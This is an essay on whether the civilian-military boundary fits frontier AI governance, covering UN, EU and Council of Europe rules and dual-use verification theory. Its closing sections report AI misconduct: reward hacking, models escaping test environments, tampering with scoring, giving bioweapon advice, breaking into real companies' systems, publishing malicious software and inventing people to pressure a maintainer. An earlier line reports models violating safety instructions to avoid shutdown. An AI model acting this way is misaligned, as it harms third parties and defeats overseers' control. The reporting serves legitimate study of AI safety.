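# Whether Civilian Versus Military Is the Right Boundary for Governing Frontier AI Risk

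## Where laws and United Nations bodies separate civilian from military AI

Many of the rules that governments have agreed for artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to civilian uses or systems. These rules draw a civil-military line, which means they treat an AI system differently depending on whether its developer, user or purpose is military. Since 2024, the United Nations, the European Union and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU) have each drawn this line in a different place. Its position matters a good deal for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because a company can sell the same model to a bank and to a defence ministry.

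### The two United Nations resolutions

The General Assembly handles military and civilian AI on separate tracks. The military track is based on *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The resolution covers the whole life cycle of AI capabilities "applied in the military domain", from pre-design through procurement and sale to decommissioning, and it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

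The civilian track is based on the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, which sets the rules for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss that assessment, among other topics. The resolution limits its own scope and the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain" and excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes".

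Both limits appear in the preambles. The operative paragraph that gives the Panel its task refers to the risks of artificial intelligence without qualification. A lawyer could argue that the task therefore extends to military AI, since a preamble guides interpretation but does not give instructions. The UN has not made this argument, and its question-and-answer page on the Panel repeats the limit as a fact about the Panel's scope.

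The non-military wording is older than the Panel. In March 2024, the Assembly limited its first general resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, to non-military systems. The Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which states promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue, was also limited to non-military AI. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on turning that promise into a resolution and published a first draft on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

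The limit became firmer over the next few months of drafting. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 4 June 2025, uses the words "non-military domain" once, to describe the Compact. Read strictly, the words did not limit either of the new bodies. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital still read them as a limit, and warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that they risked excluding many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications.

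A week after that warning, the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), published on 24 June, made the limit explicit by confining the resolution to AI outside the military domain, which excludes the armed forces' development and use of AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* listed this among the additions. The wording described the resolution but did not specify what the experts might do once appointed. The fourth revision, from 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that version almost word for word. None of these drafts gives a reason for the change.

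### Which body may study a civilian model with military consequences

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, and testers find that it gives real help with designing a pathogen. The Panel can study the model, since nobody built it for military purposes, and it can study how a criminal might use it. It is doubtful whether the Panel can also study how a state weapons programme might use it.

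On the military track, resolution 79/239 clearly covers an army's use of the model but may not cover the civilian laboratory that trained it. The resolution's list of life-cycle stages includes design and development, which arguably extends its scope to the laboratory, but the same sentence excludes the civilian domain.

Neither resolution defines "military domain". UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, called the definition a central challenge and observed that states and regions understand its scope differently. Depending on how strictly the term is read, both tracks may examine the model, or neither may keep examining it once it moves between civilian and military use.

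The Panel read its mandate strictly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons, as Resolution 79/325 requires. It also treats the risks of malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside the mandate, so far as they concern the military domain. The resolution mentions neither chemistry nor biology, so the Panel inferred this exclusion. The Panel could have defended a narrower one, since a commercial model does not become "artificial intelligence for military purposes" merely because a state might abuse it.

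Malicious use by non-state actors stayed within the Panel's scope, and the Panel listed it among its evidence gaps. It reported studies showing that AI is progressively lowering the expertise people need to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but judged the extent of the risk poorly understood. The division is odd because a laboratory test of how much a model helps with a pathogen yields the same result whoever is asking, yet the Panel may discuss that result in connection with a terrorist group but not a state's weapons programme.

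The restriction matters less for loss of control. The Panel reported that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. These findings are about models in general, so defence ministries can use them too, though the Panel is not allowed to examine how they apply to the ministries' own systems.

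The Panel may choose topics for additional briefs. Those it has suggested range from child safety to AI in space, but none addresses the boundary between civilian and military AI. Its first comprehensive report to the United Nations is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In the same UN session, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may reconsider the Panel's terms. That review is the first scheduled opportunity to change the boundary.

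### What the military track did in 2026

The military track began when Resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have had their own talks in Geneva for over a decade. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) counts 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. Many of those states wanted rules on how armed forces apply AI, not on the underlying technology. Because that technology includes general-purpose models, this preference partly explains why the military and civilian tracks rarely overlap.

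In December 2025 the Assembly voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges on the survey's results. The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, two weeks before the Panel's report came out. The thirteen sessions included cyber operations and biological and chemical weapons, so they covered the subject that the Panel set aside.

Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, that the United States did not attend, and that participants reached no consensus on a response. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, and Russia opposed any binding measure. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* found that most states favoured a new, permanent UN process, with an open-ended working group as the obvious candidate, and expected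 the choice of process to wait for the autonomous weapons talks. Participants left that choice to the General Assembly's autumn session.

For frontier models, the bigger weakness is institutional. The civilian track has forty appointed scientists and a secretariat. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the exchanges on the military track were due to produce a written factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee. UNIDIR opened a research centre on AI, peace and security on the last day of the meeting. The centre could take up questions that the Panel has set aside, but no state is bound to discuss its findings.

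In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) objected to the meeting's premise, writing that delegates kept treating military AI as a distinct domain even though it frequently builds on general-purpose models from companies that sell to both civilian and military markets. Most of the large technology firms in the business took no active part in the meeting.

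### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to ministries and private contractors alike. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had excluded only military purposes, and negotiators later added defence and national security.

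"Exclusively" does less than it seems to. It does not sort products into military ones and civilian ones for good. Together with "in so far", it makes the exclusion follow the purpose, so that the same software can be inside the Act in one office and outside it in another. Recital 24, the passage of the preamble that explains the clause, works through the cases:

| Situation | Who must comply | Military use |
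|---|---|---|
| A company supplies a system for military purposes only | Nobody | Outside the Act |
| A company supplies a system for military and civilian purposes | The company | Outside the Act |
| An army takes up a system sold for civilian purposes | The company, for its civilian product | Outside the Act |
| A police force or relief agency takes up a military system, even temporarily | Whoever puts it to the new use, unless it complies already | Outside the Act while the use stays military |

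The second row matters most because it means a supplier cannot escape the Act by adding an army to its list of customers. The fourth row makes compliance the responsibility of what may be the party least able to ensure it. A relief agency that borrows a military image-analysis system, for example, has to make it comply but may know very little about how the contractor built it.

The Act treats general-purpose models with systemic risk differently because it regulates models separately from systems. A model becomes part of a system once a developer adds components such as an interface. The Act's heaviest model duties fall on companies that place systemic-risk models on the EU market. It identifies these models partly by the computation used to train them. The companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.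 Bruun and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies lists four risks to assess by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two are ordinarily considered military subjects, but EU law covers them through its rules for the civilian market.

As the Act is written, a company keeps its duties for such a model when an army uses it. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) names AI systems but not models. The exclusion for scientific research a few paragraphs later names both, so the drafters could have named models in the military exclusion too. If an army builds a targeting aid on a commercial model, the targeting aid falls outside the Act, but the company still owes its duties for the model.

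Two gaps remain. The first is that a company might train a model only for defence ministries. Article 2(3) also excludes areas outside EU law and preserves member states' powers over national security. A government would surely argue that this covers a defence-only model, although the wording about systems supports the opposite conclusion. The second gap is in incident reporting. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI *system*, and it does not cover an army's system. If a commercial model behaves dangerously in military use, the army has no duty under the Act to tell the company, and it is unclear whether the company would have to report the failure if it found out.

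Meanwhile, the EU has begun to disregard the line in its spending policy. Bruun and colleagues note that the Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 includes defence among its eleven flagship sectors, which they call a departure from the EU's traditional separation. The strategy changes what the EU promotes, but not the scope of the AI Act.

### The Council of Europe's two clauses

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has no equivalent of the word "exclusively". Article 3 covers defence and national security in separate clauses and treats them differently.

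The convention excludes all matters relating to national defence, whatever their purpose and without conditions. A state may also choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and its democratic institutions. According to the official explanatory report, the convention still covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security.

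An intelligence agency therefore gets a conditional exemption from the convention and an unconditional one from the EU Act. The convention matters less for frontier models than this comparison might suggest, because it binds states, which must then decide how to deal with private developers. Under Article 16, states must require testing of AI systems before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Unlike the EU Act, the article puts no duty directly on the company that makes a model.

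### The reasons for the exclusions, and the replies

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention exclude military AI mainly because of limits on the two organisations' legal authority, not because their drafters argued that it is safer. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the organisation's work.

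The argument that a body lacks competence over military matters is close to conclusive for the Council of Europe but weaker for the EU. In October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security aim does not by itself put a measure beyond EU law, and that EU privacy law still governed the duties governments had placed on telecommunications companies. The judgments depended on a particular directive and did not address what states do with their own agencies. Even so, they suggest that the treaty did not force the EU to exempt private contractors as fully as it did. The argument does not apply to the General Assembly, because the UN Charter lets it discuss peace, security and disarmament, and it adopted both resolutions itself.

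Governments at the UN most loudly cite sovereignty as the reason for separating civilian from military AI. The United States voted for the military resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation objecting to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. But Washington also rejected the civilian Global Dialogue and did not attend its launch, so its objection cannot justify separating the two. Just Security offers a plainer explanation, that states with strong armed forces and advanced AI have seen how well the technology works on the battlefield and are wary of new law that would constrain them.

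Recital 24 gives a third reason, that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is persuasive for targeting decisions, since the laws of war already set out the duties of whoever orders an attack, but much weaker for what happens before an attack. Joris and colleagues reply that research, procurement, everyday use and the collection of data for target lists all fall within the ordinary scope of human rights law, and that the Geneva debate barely covered the duties of companies. The laws of war also barely address whether a company tested its model for dangerous abilities before selling it.

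Secrecy is the least developed of the reasons. Recital 24 comes closest to it by mentioning the operational needs of national security work. An outside inspection of a deployed military system could expose targets, methods or weaknesses. This concern does not apply to a commercial model before sale, because the company can test the model and report the results without learning anything about the army's plans.

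Joris and colleagues propose that states build military rules on existing frameworks, including the EU Act, the Council of Europe convention and resolution 78/265. All three leave military AI out of their scope. Negotiators can borrow their content, such as duties of transparency and oversight, but states would have to make a new decision to apply any of it to armed forces.

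## Whether civilian and military AI can be told apart

A rule that treats military AI differently works only if someone can recognise military AI. Critics of the civil-military line doubt that anyone can, at least for general-purpose models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, makes the strongest claim. It lists "dual-use inseparability" among the reasons AI should be harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

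Whether civilian and military AI can be told apart depends partly on who is trying to do it. A company knows when it has sold a model to a defence ministry, and a national regulator can ask to see the contract, but a rival government can't. The incentive to disguise a system also depends on the rule. A treaty limiting military AI would give states a reason to pass off military systems as civilian, while the EU AI Act, which exempts military systems, gives suppliers a reason to present civilian systems as military. Most of the research is about rival governments, so it describes the hardest version of the problem.

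### Why some dual-use technologies defeat agreements

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain part of this difference by two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military version differs in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it would take to convert the civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring, because a violation can take place openly inside a civilian facility.

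Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, a country reveals more sensitive information by allowing monitoring. For example, inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones also learn its trade secrets and how many drones the country could build in a war.

States can often cope when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, or when inspecting it would expose other activities, as long as they face only one of these problems. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because nuclear plants stand apart from other military and industrial activity, so a visit reveals little else. Ships are used throughout military and commercial life, but a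 battleship is recognisable by its large guns, heavy armour and distinctive construction, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 included no inspections.

When a technology has both problems, only intrusive inspection would settle what it is for, but that inspection would expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and satellites moved into it over time. In the 1960s satellites were few and did narrow jobs, so the United States thought its own intelligence could verify the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces had begun to rely on satellites for much more. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose information at "unacceptable risk".

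Long-range military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. A proposed missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, space rockets had grown larger, and American negotiators had stopped demanding inspections. How easily military and civilian uses can be told apart therefore depends partly on choices about engineering and deployment.

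The full data set covers 24 technologies over 29 periods. Five of the periods fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. This evidence is decent but thin. The researchers did the coding themselves, and in their summary they count motor vehicles as strong support for the theory without recording any attempt to limit them.

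AI is not among the 24 technologies because the data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not enabling technologies. Vaynman and Volpe extend the theory to AI only in their conclusion, predicting that it will fall in the dead zone. They expect any sign of military purpose to lie deep in a system's code, which states will refuse to show because it could reveal too much about other forces and products. They make this prediction about AI as a whole, and it may hold better for some parts of AI than for others.

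### Hickey's four stages

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the theory to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are included in this class. Hickey treats the integration of foundation models as high and argues that their distinguishability varies during development.

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability | Main reason |
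|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low | Most training data is general, and adapting a model takes little more |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low | Details are secret, and a finished model fits in files that are easy to move |
| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium | Large data centres are visible, but chips have many uses |
| Model | Generality | Falls as models generalise | Long-term planning helps a business and an army alike |
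| Model | Specialist knowledge | Falls as it improves in sensitive fields | Biology serves both medicine and weapons |
| Model | Uncertainty about abilities | Falls as uncertainty grows | States test military uses in secret |
| System | Hardware | High | Weapons are specialised, and outsiders can watch tests and deployments |
| System | Software | Medium | The same program can serve both, so the user's identity matters |
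| System | Information environment | Medium | Models make deception cheaper but also help analysts detect it |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military versions diverge | A drone needs fast navigation on board; an office assistant does not |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls as civilian progress carries over | A better research assistant also speeds up weapons research |

Computing power is the most promising input to monitor because it is physical. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. Satellites and sensors could detect the electricity use, water use and heat of a large training run. It is harder to tell whether the computing is for civilian or military purposes. Battlefield equipment tends to need durable, secure chips more than fast ones, which gives observers a hint, but intelligence analysis and weapons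 research can run on ordinary chips in ordinary buildings.

Hickey gives models no fixed rating, but argues that civilian and military models become harder to tell apart as they become more capable and general. Models have advanced greatly in both respects since July 2024, so by this reasoning they are now harder to tell apart than they were then.

Aegis, an American missile defence system that used narrow machine learning, is a contrasting case at the system stage. It could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could therefore signal that it was defending against Iran and not threatening Russia. Hickey reports that Vladimir Putin supported a deployment in 2009. Software that generalises from one kind of missile to another would weaken the signal to Russia, although the interceptors would still need changing.

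Hickey expected the usage rules of frontier developers, all of them American at the time, to keep models out of some military settings. That part of Hickey's case is now weaker because Chinese firms have also produced state-of-the-art models, trained on chips that complied with American export controls, as Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage*.

### The cost of converting a civilian model

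Converting a civilian AI model to military use involves research on the military task, adaptation, testing, and connection to military hardware and networks. A long and expensive conversion gives outsiders more to notice.

Adapting the model itself to a new use costs less when the model is general. A narrow model usually has to learn a new job almost from scratch. Gupta and Reddie give the example of a crop-monitoring model, which would need substantial retraining or a new design before it could identify military targets. A foundation model already has many of the relevant skills, so a developer can fine-tune it (train it further on a small specialised data set) for much less than the original training cost. A model tuned for commercial logistics, for example, is close to one that plans military supply.

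Some narrow models are also easy to convert if the harmful task is similar to the useful one. Software that predicts which molecules are toxic, for example, can help a chemist avoid them or look for them. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours.

The other costs do not fall in the same way. An army still has to test the system in combat conditions, make it work with older equipment and train its people. Hickey expresses the overall relationship between civilian and military gains as a ratio. If an advance improves civilian capabilities by x per cent and military ones by y per cent, then y/x measures how much carries over, and a value near 1 means that the two are hard to separate. A 20 per cent civilian gain that brought a 5 per cent military gain would give 0.25. There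 is no agreed unit for measuring either kind of capability, so the ratio is more a way of thinking about the relationship than a measurement of it.

In mid-2024, Hickey judged the ratio to be low because models were unreliable and armed forces had barely adopted them. Less than a year later, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) described military systems as increasingly reliant on publicly available cloud computing and foundation models, to the point that technical staff might contribute to such systems without knowing it.

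### What an inspector would learn at each step

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to a bank and a defence ministry. A foreign inspector wants to know whether the project is military.

An inspector at a company's data centre can estimate how much computing power the company has and perhaps whether it is training a large model. The chips don't indicate whether the work is civilian or military, though the building's owner and location may. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies may often be able to identify the relevant military sites, which would make checks on civilian computing unnecessary, but it adds that some dangerous military uses may not need a site that is easy to detect.

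Examining the training run reveals a little more. The main data set is broad and would look much the same for a civilian or military buyer. Fine-tuning data can be much clearer evidence, and thousands of labelled satellite images of mobile missile launchers would leave little doubt about military use. But a defence ministry can fine-tune the model later and somewhere else, and it would probably refuse to show foreigners images that reveal what its satellites can detect.

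Inspectors under missile treaties could rely on physical measurements that other experts could check, but a finished AI model is a file of numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds nothing comparable for AI, because methods for reading a model's inner workings can't yet give conclusive evidence. Inspectors can test what a model does, but a good score at route planning doesn't show whether the model is civilian or military, since haulage firms and armies both plan routes.

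An inspector can tell civilian from military AI only by examining the deployed products. The bank's version looks for fraud, while the ministry's analyzes drone footage and proposes targets. But this inspection also shows the inspector what the ministry most wants to hide. The finding may not last, because the ministry can change the software after the visit. Hickey notes that it would be hard to confirm that a weapon keeps using a particular model.

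Evidence of purpose therefore comes late. Both customers have the same model, and if it can help someone make a pathogen, it could do so before either of them signed a contract. A rule that applies only once the user is known takes effect after the company should have tested the model for that ability and protected it against theft.

Special chips might one day make some of the evidence available earlier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes hardware that would lock itself on detecting that it is operating a military drone, and calls the idea speculative. It also describes chips that would block the training of models on risky biological data outside controlled facilities, without having to determine whether the user was a soldier.

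### Systems that are easy to recognise

"Inseparable" is still too strong a word for civilian and military AI in general. Gupta and Reddie describe Ukraine's forces using modest hardware to run models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They also describe *Zhousidun*, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model has no obvious civilian use.

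Some products built on general models also have a recognisable purpose. Hickey mentions Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, which were being tested in 2024 for battlefield assessment and planning. A defence ministry and its supplier can just as easily tell that a commercial model copied onto a classified network is for military use, but a foreign government would find the copy almost impossible to see. A national law could therefore use the civil-military line in such a case, even though compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify.

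Because weapons are visible, Hickey concludes that limits on weapon platforms, such as missiles and the vehicles that carry weapons, are more workable than limits on models. Developers keep making models more general, while missiles can still be defined by their range and launcher. The precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles and watched their destruction. A similar agreement for AI could restrict how states combine foundation models with missiles or with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

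This is persuasive for large weapons but much less so for small ones. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as distinguishable until 2006 and put them in the dead zone after that, when commercial competition had made similar machines cheap and common. States considered limits but agreed on none. Gupta and Reddie observe that armed forces now often build cheap uncrewed systems from commercial parts and guide them with fairly simple models, so the platforms hardest to limit are among those AI is changing most.

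Platform limits would also do nothing about dangers that don't involve a platform, such as a model that helps a terrorist group with a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. They make sense for Hickey's concern, which was escalation between states.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that the civilian and military uses of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable, but argues that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would stand out from most civilian AI work. Such a project would need the largest data centres, and nobody would have built its product into the economy until it succeeded. This is the profile that Vaynman and Volpe find most favourable to agreement. The distinction could weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power. It is also based on a project's size, so it would cover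 a company's project as well as an army's.

### Whether a purpose test could replace the line

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons prohibit materials based on their purpose, whether the holder is civilian or military. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose.

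Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons, as well as military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may therefore keep a poisonous rocket fuel. Making nerve agent for use as a weapon is prohibited, even for a private company.

The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check besides the owner's word. A firm that claims to make pesticide but holds far more of an ingredient than its output requires would need to explain the excess. Quantities are weaker evidence in biology, because a small sample of microbes can grow into a large stock. The Biological Weapons Convention also has weaker institutions. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), it relies mainly on members' commitments and exchanges of information, without a strong central authority.

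In principle, the criterion already works for the use of AI. The European Leadership Network notes that the bans on chemical and biological weapons apply whether or not AI is involved. A government that uses a commercial model to design a nerve agent for war breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, and nobody has to decide whether the model was military. A purpose test could also handle a case like *Zhousidun*, where the purpose is evident from the data.

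A general-purpose model is much harder to classify. Its developer can truthfully say that it is meant to help with whatever customers ask, and nearly any ability is consistent with that purpose. There is also no equivalent of a suspicious quantity, since anyone who has the file can easily copy it. A customer service chatbot that could also plan the synthesis of a nerve agent would look odd if its maker had built it only for customer service, but if it were built on a frontier model, the ability would simply come from that model. The Centre for Future Generations' *double edged tech* likewise finds it unclear whether the existing weapons treaties could assess the capabilities of such a technology.

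Gupta and Reddie try to fix the test by adding capability. They define AI weaponisation as the intentional use of a system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or a system's "objective immediate capability" to do so. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and not enough for prevention. Under this definition, a system that can design novel pathogens or produce attacks on unknown software flaws counts as weaponised, whatever its developer intended.

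Extending the purpose test to cover credible misuse gives up much of what made it a test of purpose. The extended test also covers a wide range of models, because attackers and the engineers who fix software use the same skill to find its flaws. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a large model in benign use when there is no credible misuse scenario, but a frontier model that is good at programming will rarely meet that condition.

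Another option is to infer purpose from how people use a model. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a group of outside experts, proposes a list of warning signs, such as making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual patterns of questions on chemical synthesis platforms, and sensitive questions sent through anonymised connections. The companies that run the platforms would hold much of this evidence, but they would have no record of someone who used a private computer to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The same experts warn that automated and remotely operated laboratories could change the traditional signs of chemical weapons work, partly by reducing the need for human expertise. AI may therefore make the older purpose test harder to apply too.

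Vaynman and Volpe similarly advise regulating behaviour rather than possession for technologies in the dead zone. For example, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which other states could observe most easily. Vaynman and Volpe concede that governments can then respond only after the damage is done, a risk they think states may tolerate. That may be reasonable for an incident between two armies, but the risk is too great when the damage could be an engineered pandemic.

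## Misalignment and accidents in civilian and military systems

Even if officials could always tell military AI from civilian AI, a civil-military line would suit frontier risk only if most of the danger lay on one side of it. Critics of the line assume that it does not, because misalignment, accidents and help with weapons can come from either side. Help with weapons usually involves someone who wants to do harm, but misalignment and accidents do not, so the evidence about them concerns how developers train models and how people use them.

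### Misalignment, unreliability and accidents of interaction

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a slightly broader definition, in which alignment is whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it. The broader definition matters because in the most serious known cases of 2026, the model pursued its assigned task but did things along the way that nobody wanted.

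An unreliable system has the right goal but pursues it badly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

An accident of interaction comes from how people and systems work together. A commander may defer to a faulty plan because the software has usually been right, or a tester may tell a model that it has no internet access when it does. One event can involve all of these failures, which makes its causes hard to determine.

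### How training produces conduct that nobody wanted

A developer first trains a frontier model to predict text from a broad collection of data, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its skills. The eventual user's identity doesn't affect this training, since the model may not have a user yet.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model a very large number of practice tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, and an automatic check scores each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. But the check is only a proxy for what the developer wants. If a program can pass the check without working, a model that finds this shortcut earns the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. A defence ministry that trained a model to plan supply routes would have the same problem, and might find it harder to correct because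 peacetime offers few chances to test how a plan would work in war.

Flawed training tasks are common even at a company that looks for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the US company, which makes the Claude models, froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 per cent of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The company had been producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

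The habits a model learns from such tasks can spread to other situations. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The company discarded three days of training to get rid of the habit.

It later tested the effect on purpose by training a large model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with the mechanism that scored it. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

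This experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to much worse conduct. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Anthropic chose only flawed tasks, whereas ordinary training mixes them with sound ones. Anthropic does not think reward hacking is the only cause of misalignment. When it searched one model's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and the biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

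Testing before release is supposed to catch flaws left by training. This is difficult because, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out, testers have to establish whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the opportunity, not only what it can do. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date, but warned that the model's greater skill also made it better at working around restrictions.

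A customer adapts and uses the model only after all this. A ministry's fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the model's existing tendencies. If the ministry trained a frontier model from scratch, it would have to solve the same problems as a company.

### What commercial models did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic followed on 30 July with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of three organisations.

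In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems then installed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

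Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would make them accidents of interaction. It revised that judgment in September, after its researchers had re-run the models from various points in the incidents while changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the network was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, even though the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence on its own were also much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system.

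Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. It also reported a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, and no model pursued a goal beyond its task in any of the four. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

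UK AISI also had an incident that month, during cyber tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

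In some of the runs where Mythos 5 overstepped, faulty instructions made it look as though the task had no legitimate solution, and UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep. But Mythos 5 also overstepped when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

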